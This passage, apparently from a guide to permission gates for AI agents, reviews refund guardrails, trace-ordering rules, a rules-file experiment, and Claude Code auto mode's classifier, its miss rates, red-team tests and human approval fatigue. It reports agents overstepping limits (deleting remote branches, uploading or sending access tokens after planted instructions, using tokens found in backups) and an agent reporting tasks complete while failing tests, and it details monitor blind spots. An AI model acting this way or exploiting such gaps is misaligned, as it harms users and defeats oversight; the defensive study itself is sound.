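| Approval above $200 | The $480 refund, until a supervisor answers | Three refunds of $160 |
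| Output guardrail | A final reply that promises the wrong amount | The refund and the email, which have already gone out |

Each of the three smaller refunds is below the limit, but together they add up to $480. The approval function also receives the run's context, so the developer could keep a running total there. A total for one run would still miss three refunds made in separate conversations. To catch those, the function would have to look up the order's earlier refunds in the payment service's accounts.

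The email to the customer also needs its own check. The agent sends it by calling `send_email`, and an output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, not that call.

### Agentao's rules for the order of events

The SDK's default trace records that a tool ran, but not the decision to let it run. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that decides before running each call whether to allow it, deny it or prompt a person. The harness's trace should contain that decision for every call.

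Agentao applies its rules in a fixed order. Built-in safety checks come first, followed by the limits of read-only mode and any prohibitions for that run. Next come the rules of the host (the application in which the agent runs), then the defaults for the current permission mode, and finally the tool's own confirmation setting. The first matching host rule determines the outcome, so if the shop had a broad host rule that allowed all payment tools, Agentao would never reach the setting on `issue_refund` that requires confirmation.

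Jin and colleagues require the following events, where "<" means "comes earlier in the trace than":

```
every attempted call:   a permission decision exists
every executed call:    decision < start < completed or failed
every refused call:     a decision exists, and the outcome is "cancelled"
```

An auditor can run these rules over a trace automatically, grouping events by the call's identifier. For one call to `issue_refund`, the results could be:

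| Events found | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, start, completed | Passes | The record of this call has the required events in order |
| Start, completed | Decision missing | The refund ran with no recorded permission |
| Allow, start | Outcome missing | The harness may have crashed, and the money may or may not have left |
| Deny | Outcome missing | The record of the refusal is unfinished |
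| Deny, start, completed | Contradiction | A call ran after the harness refused it |

The shop's original three-line log would fail the rules on every line, since it contains outcomes with no decisions or starts. However, the rules would not catch the blocked first refund, because they can flag a call only if at least one of its events is in the trace. To find calls that are missing altogether, an auditor would have to compare the trace with the tool requests in the model's messages.

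Jin and colleagues' pseudocode does not fully follow these rules. It adds start and outcome events only for calls that the harness allowed, so every refused call would lack its "cancelled" outcome. A malformed call gets an error message but no decision event. The pseudocode also adds the start event after the tool has run, so a crash during the payment would leave a record only of the decision to allow it.

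Approval records are also incomplete. The pseudocode records the decision to prompt before the person answers, but not the answer. If the refund then starts, an auditor can infer that somebody approved it, but not who. Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with three use cases but do not measure how reliably Agentao records events or enforces permissions.

### Written rules compared with an enforced limit

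Instead of using these checks, the shop could instruct the agent to ask a supervisor before refunding more than $200. Programmers often give coding agents similar instructions in a rules file, which the agents read from the project's main folder before they start. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

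Three of the agents, all except Gemini CLI, faced four temptations. In the first, a service refused a request, but a forbidden older route would have worked. In the second, the agent could use a destructive administrative command as a shortcut. In the third, text planted in the project contained an instruction to send the agent's access token to another address. In the fourth, a file included a recommendation for an invented software package. Each agent met each temptation in five small projects under three conditions, for a total of 180 runs: no file, the rules file with an added rule about that temptation, and a neutral file of similar length.

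For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter between the agent and a simulated service. The gate contained no model. It compared each request with a fixed list, blocked the forbidden ones and logged them. The table shows how many runs included a forbidden request:

| Temptation | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
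| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests in the first two columns, all from OpenCode. In the last column, all seven runs got a request through to the service, which itself refused the requests in three of those runs. The package test had no gate, and one agent added the invented package with the neutral file.

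Dhuri had also planned to run the first two conditions without the gate, but an error in the launch script left those runs out. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a crossing. Three attempts against two is not evidence of a difference, and the 15 runs per condition fell below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set for a verdict.

The best sign that the file influenced behaviour is OpenCode's use of an access token that agents could find in the project. OpenCode used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using credentials that the agent had not been given for the task, and in the five runs with that file, no such token reached the service. But in one of those runs, OpenCode tried the destructive command with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate stopped it.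 That run included seven blocked requests in all. Five runs are very few, but they fit the view that a written rule can make a violation less likely without ruling it out.

The file also had an unplanned effect on ordinary programming tasks. One line required a unique key on any request that a client might repeat, so the software would not apply a payment twice. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the first line even when the task did not mention such keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete despite passing fewer than half of the hidden tests. The other three agents read the same text differently and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points, but Codex CLI's reading was defensible, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such a file as a control.

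A gate applies the same list to every agent, but someone must be able to write that list in advance. Dhuri's gate could match exact addresses, which is much easier than recognizing a dishonest refund request.

An auditor has to check the gate's records to find the blocked requests. They never reached the simulated service, so its log didn't include them. Dhuri's own scoring code missed them too, and he had to count them from the gate's records.

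### Deciding which actions to gate

OpenAI suggests approval pauses for side effects such as cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive actions on outside servers. Agentao's mode for project work allows controlled file edits, prompts for broad shell or network actions and denies destructive commands. Four criteria account for most of these choices:

| Criterion | Question | Little need for a gate | Strong need for a gate |
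|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can the shop undo the action? | Drafting an email | Sending the email |
| Reach | How many people or systems does it affect? | One customer's order | Every open order |
| Cost | How much would a mistake cost? | A $15 refund | A $480 refund |
| Authorization | Did someone entitled to do so ask for this action? | Refunding the order the customer wrote about | Refunding a different customer's order |

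It makes sense to check authorization first. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends checking the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time against a written scope. The harness should deny anything outside that scope and pause for approval if an action is ambiguous or high-risk. In the shop's case, it should reject a refund to the wrong customer, however small. Whether a person needs to review a legitimate request then depends on how reversible the action is, how much it affects and what it costs. Asking a person to approve every request would be slow, and the protection would still depend on how well that person reviewed each one.

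Text that an agent reads while working cannot authorize anything. In one of Dhuri's neutral-file runs, OpenCode sent its token to the planted address after reading in the project notes that the step "needs no approval". It mentioned the oddity in its final message, after it had sent the token. Similarly, a customer who asks for a refund cannot waive the supervisor's approval by writing that the shop has already given it.

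The gate also needs facts that the model cannot make up. In one of Agentao's use cases, the harness automatically sends a support reply if its "confidence" is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number as an argument and may give a high one even when it is mistaken. The refund amount is a safer basis for a rule, because the payment service pays out the same figure that the gate checked.

Some agents run at night or on a schedule, when nobody can answer a prompt. For these, Jin and colleagues have the operator decide beforehand which tools the agent may use, and the run fails visibly if it needs any others. The shop could let its overnight agent issue refunds up to $200 and leave larger ones for a supervisor in the morning.

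## A model that checks tool calls: Claude Code's auto mode

The gate in Dhuri's experiment could block only the requests on its list. A coding agent can write almost any shell command, and nobody can list all the dangerous ones in advance. Anthropic therefore built auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides whether a command may run.

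Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and over time many stopped paying close attention. Some switched the prompts off. Examples of the risk in Anthropic's internal incident log include agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager".

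Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview in March 2026. It warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it knew too little about the user's systems. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs still start in manual mode.

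### Which calls reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do commands that the user's own settings allow. Auto mode suspends any setting broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review. Developers can inspect them later in version control, which keeps a history of the code, and a check on every edit would slow down routine work.
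3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, edits elsewhere on the machine and the start of a subagent.

Anthropic has since added exceptions. Under the current rules in its *Permission modes*, edits to certain protected files, such as version-control data and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even inside the project. Users can also write rules that make Claude Code always block a command or always ask a person, and it applies those rules before consulting the classifier.

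The first tier can still let something harmful through, because a user may allow a test command without anticipating every argument the agent could add to it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a setting, `classifyAllShell`, that sends every shell command to the classifier, though each command then takes longer.

### A fast filter and a slower second check

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it reads the conversation and the proposed call and produces a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the call. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers no, the call runs.

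If the first stage flags the call, the second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, which is to reason carefully before deciding. The servers can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing because only that instruction has changed. Most calls pass the first stage, so the reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

Both stages use a prompt that tells the classifier to judge what an action would do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. The default prompt has more than twenty rules for blocking actions. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Users can edit these rules, add exceptions and list the servers and repositories they trust.

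### Checks on tool results and subagents

A separate check scans tool results, such as web pages, files and command output, before the agent reads them. If a result seems to contain planted instructions, the check adds a warning to the agent's context but doesn't remove the text. The agent could still follow the instructions, but the classifier could then block the resulting call.

Subagents need further checks because of how they receive their work. In a subagent's conversation, the parent agent's instructions take the place of the user's message. A task that the parent invented would therefore look like something the user had requested. Auto mode deals with this at three points:

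- Before the subagent starts, the classifier reviews the task description and can refuse it.
- While the subagent works, its calls go through the same tiers as the parent's.
- When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its final report. If it finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

The last check can't undo anything the subagent has already done. The first check may be missing from older sessions. Anthropic described it in March, but according to its *Choose a permission mode*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 did not review the task description. An auditor needs the version number to know which checks applied.

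### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. It removes tool results because attackers can plant text in them. The classifier can often recognize a harmful action without those results. For example, sending passwords to an unknown server is suspicious whatever prompted it.

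Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Because Claude Code removes tool results, the classifier can lack information it needs to judge a call. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. The classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, picked a colleague's job with a similar name, or made the ID up.

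Later versions give the classifier some of the missing facts without the raw text. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the repository and gives the classifier the result. A developer's code can also attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name appears only in earlier command output, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

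Compaction can remove information too. If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier looks for that sentence in the conversation each time it checks a call. If compaction has dropped it, the classifier may allow the push. Anthropic recommends a fixed blocking rule for any limit that must last.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks a call, the rejection message includes a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of a rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". In some earlier versions it contained only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A trace that stores this reason may show that the classifier applied a rule, but not why.

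Repeated refusals are the escalation trigger. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the next action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session count, and users cannot change either threshold.

In Anthropic's March design, Claude Code ended a run with no person attached when the run reached a threshold. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. When these runs reach the threshold, Claude Code no longer passes the decision to anyone unless the developer has connected a tool that can answer permission prompts.

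Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict, for example because its reply is unreadable. This is the safer default, but the screen where users review blocked actions leaves out these failures. For a shell command, that screen may also show the agent's description instead of the command itself. A company that wants the exact input of each blocked call can collect it with a hook.

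The record also needs protection from the agent. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier's default rules have prohibited Claude from writing to its own session transcripts, but it may read them.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured false positives on real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on two sets of dangerous actions, one real and one synthetic:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
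|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use and also the least certain. It represents about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

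Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In its later study of 1,053 testers, however, most approved a dangerous command.

### An example with 10,010 calls

Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones, and the classifier performs as it did on the real calls in Anthropic's tests. The results, rounded to whole calls, would be:

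| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 850 | 40 |
| Dangerous calls blocked | 9 | 8 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 1 | 2 |
| Share of blocks that were mistaken | 99% | 83% |

With both stages, the classifier blocks 48 calls, 40 of them harmless. Its false-positive rate is only 0.4%, but harmless calls outnumber dangerous ones a thousand to one. If the agents made one dangerous call instead of ten, about 98% of the blocks would be mistaken.

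Mistaken blocks are tolerable because they rarely stop the work. The agent usually tries another approach, and at a rate of 0.4%, it would take an average of 5,000 harmless calls to produce twenty mistaken blocks. But they can cluster. If the classifier doesn't recognize a company's internal server, it may block every attempt to use it.

The example also shows that a count of refusals is weak evidence that the classifier works. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts included a refusal, and the article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. To tell whether the refusals were correct, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

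An auditor who reads all 48 refusals would find eight dangerous attempts but neither of the two misses. Those are among the 9,962 calls that ran, and a random sample of 100 of them would have only about a 2% chance of including either. The auditor would do better to search the trace for particular kinds of action, such as deletions and uploads, and compare each with what the user asked for.

### Mistaking related requests for consent

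In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history and can destroy other people's work. The request is related to the action, but the user never agreed to overwrite anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

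The shop's support agent could make the same mistake. A supervisor who writes "please sort out order 7731" has not approved a $480 refund.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's prompt but found nothing that didn't cost more than it gained. Its current documentation has a strict definition of consent. The user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous:

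| User's message | Does it authorize a force-push? |
|---|---|
| "Clean up the repo" | No |
| "You can force-push" | No, because it doesn't name the branch |
| "Force-push this branch" | Yes, once |

A later force-push needs new approval unless the user has said the permission is permanent. These rules define what the classifier should look for, but a model still has to apply them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions.

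### The August 2026 changes and Apollo Research's test

By August, Anthropic had added a category of hard denials, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who really wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier now applies its rules in this order:

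1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has said.
2. Soft denials block other destructive actions, such as force-pushes.
3. Exceptions can lift a soft denial.
4. An explicit request from the user can lift any soft denial that remains.

A company can add its own rules at each level, but a developer's personal exception can override the company's soft denial. Anything that must never happen therefore belongs in the fixed blocking rules that run before the classifier.

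The classifier also gained context about the repository. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine for one destination but leak code to another.

Many of these changes followed a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization. Its researchers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. They gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations, and Anthropic changed the classifier. Apollo then retested the classifier on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to.

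On the second set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The second set is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to that set. The published results do not include the number of attacks or the effect on false positives, so the classifier may have improved partly by blocking more tool calls overall, including harmless ones. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

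Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when something is about to execute or publish it. Measuring miss rates does not settle this. Checking earlier blocks more harmless work but gives the monitor more chances to prevent harm. If a change would leak secrets when an automated build runs, auto mode checks it when the agent commits or pushes the code, even if no build follows.

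Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that use planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when auto mode was off.

### Tests by outside researchers

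Two academic teams found much higher miss rates. Both used tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits are not, one of the weaknesses Anthropic acknowledged at launch.

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches. Each simulated system also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another user's jobs. In April 2026, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them would have affected an off-limits item. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81%.

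The classifier missed some harmful actions because it never received them. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode treats such edits as routine, so all 51 harmful ones went through. The commands were missing because of how the test was set up, but real projects also have settings files that control live systems.

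The classifier also did poorly on the calls it reviewed. It missed 64 of 91 harmful calls (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%). Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used a language model to label the actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50.

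In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and two other coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other two products blocked fewer forbidden actions, 20% and 7%.

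Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each forbidden action had broken. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, that rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose, and the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted. Approving the deletion of a colleague's files was a risky guess by the classifier, but it didn't go against any instruction.

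To test this explanation, the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as files in the development area that belonged to a particular person, and ran the classifiers on the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false positives fell from 42% to 2%. The starting figure of 16 differs from the earlier 13 because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer, but the fall to 2 is much larger than that variation.

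The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would leave things out, but Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken instructions. They also tested a setup in which Claude Code itself calls the classifier, whereas Anthropic now reviews many sessions through a check on its own servers.

The different miss rates side by side are:

| Test | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed | Harmless or permitted actions blocked |
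|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000, from a separate set |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Same separate set |
| Anthropic, Apollo Research's attacks after the changes | Not published | 7% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, calls the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% | 32% of 69 |
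| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, with the scope stated | 24 | 8% | 2% of 52 |

The classifier does best when an action is recognizably harmful or the user has stated the limits, and worst when an ordinary command is wrong only because it crosses a limit nobody mentioned. A company can't tell which of these rates applies to it without knowing how often its employees give vague instructions.

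Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, but this did not solve the problem. Misses on the original requests fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the new model had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

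Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding tool results in a separate comparison, where nine models judged the same actions under a common procedure. When the request stated the scope but the models saw no tool results, they missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, because a command to cancel a job may contain only its number. With the results included, they missed 4%. When the request didn't state the scope, tool results did not reduce the overall miss rate. Anthropic's decision to leave out tool results may therefore have little effect on misses when users are vague about scope, but increase them much more when users are precise. Anthropic removes the results because planted text in them could mislead the classifier, a risk the study did not test.

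Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When the researchers reran all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of the tasks, up from 25%.

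## Do people catch dangerous commands? The study of 1,053 testers

Auto mode and people who answer permission prompts both let some dangerous commands through. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The people approved about six in seven of them. Anthropic cites this result as one of its reasons for making auto mode the default.

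### How the experiment worked

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

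The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to spot. Writing about the results on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts do not make people behave safely, and points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands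 run.

The experiment measured only how often testers approved dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a different test.

### Fatigue explains only part of the result

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people answer many similar prompts. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

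Even early in a session, though, about five in six testers approved the command. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. Shorter sessions would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem.

The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

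### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer who could lose a week's work may read a deletion command more closely than someone paid to complete a session in a temporary environment. Some testers may have assumed, correctly, that they couldn't damage anything there. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

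The results also depend on the choice of commands. Anthropic, which makes auto mode and commissioned the comparison, hasn't published the commands or said how many different ones there were. If the vendor reused a small number of them, the 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgments by the classifier.

Clearly dangerous commands are also the kind that auto mode handles best. It often misses unstated limits. People working on their own systems may be better than auto mode at noticing these limits because they may know, for example, which jobs belong to a colleague.

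The experiment is good evidence that people doing repetitive, low-stakes work approve dangerous commands, but it does not measure how well a careful expert would protect their own production database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Anthropic's case from ordinary use

Anthropic compares auto mode with typical users, many of whom have already turned off some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

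Public reports of damage fit this account. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. Some reports involved both.

Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

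These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each mode. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged, including all 63 | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

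The two modes would be equally safe, but the flagged sessions would show the same gap that Anthropic found. The bias could also hide part of a real advantage. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish the number of sessions in each mode and the share it flagged.

Users also chose their own mode. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have put some of the most dangerous work in the manual group. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it does not show that switching modes reduced harm.

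### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference may not be a trend. Anthropic believes many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate is what one would expect if most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two people review them:

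| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 0.3 of 10, on average | 29.7 of 990, on average | 97% |

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if one catches every dangerous request and the other catches almost none. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99% of requests. The only way to tell such reviewers apart is to test how they respond to requests known to be dangerous, as Anthropic's experiment did. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request.

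Late in a session, testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands, not far above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts seem to have been little more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one.

Developers describe a mixture of habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

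| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

These answers are self-reported, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read. The last row suggests that many respondents save their attention for certain kinds of request. That could be a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, but it works only if the prompt makes the danger visible. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

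Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. If a supervisor has approved 40 small refunds in a row, the shop should not conclude that refunds no longer need approval.

An approval in a trace shows an auditor only that someone or something answered the prompt. It would help to record when the prompt appeared, when the answer came and how many prompts the person had already answered that day. A person who approves a long command within half a second of its appearance is probably acting by reflex.

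### Why users reject more plans than commands

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible, because a plan is usually written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, when the user still remembers what they wanted. But people can also reject a safe plan because it is poor or because they prefer another design, so the 39% does not measure how often people notice danger. Anthropic did not run its experiment with dangerous plans.

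Single commands also give people less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, the least informative kind of prompt. A user may be able to judge "move the customer table to the new database" but not the forty commands that carry it out.

Approving the plan does not make those commands safe, since the agent may depart from the plan or learn something that changes it. It would be sensible to ask the user to approve the plan, and to ask again before any action that can't be undone. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That would mean about eight prompts per thousand calls.

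However, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the important ones remain. It simulated users who become more likely to approve with every prompt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar idea on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

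The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but let more unrequested actions through. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, while people with rules blocked about 40%. In 114 of 140 cases, people with rules had chosen "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action. Yan cautions that people with rules saw prompts only where their rules required them, so the experiment does not show why they approved a larger share.

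### What the reviewer reads

Some dangerous requests look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the tool is permitted, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

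The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| The screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
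| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

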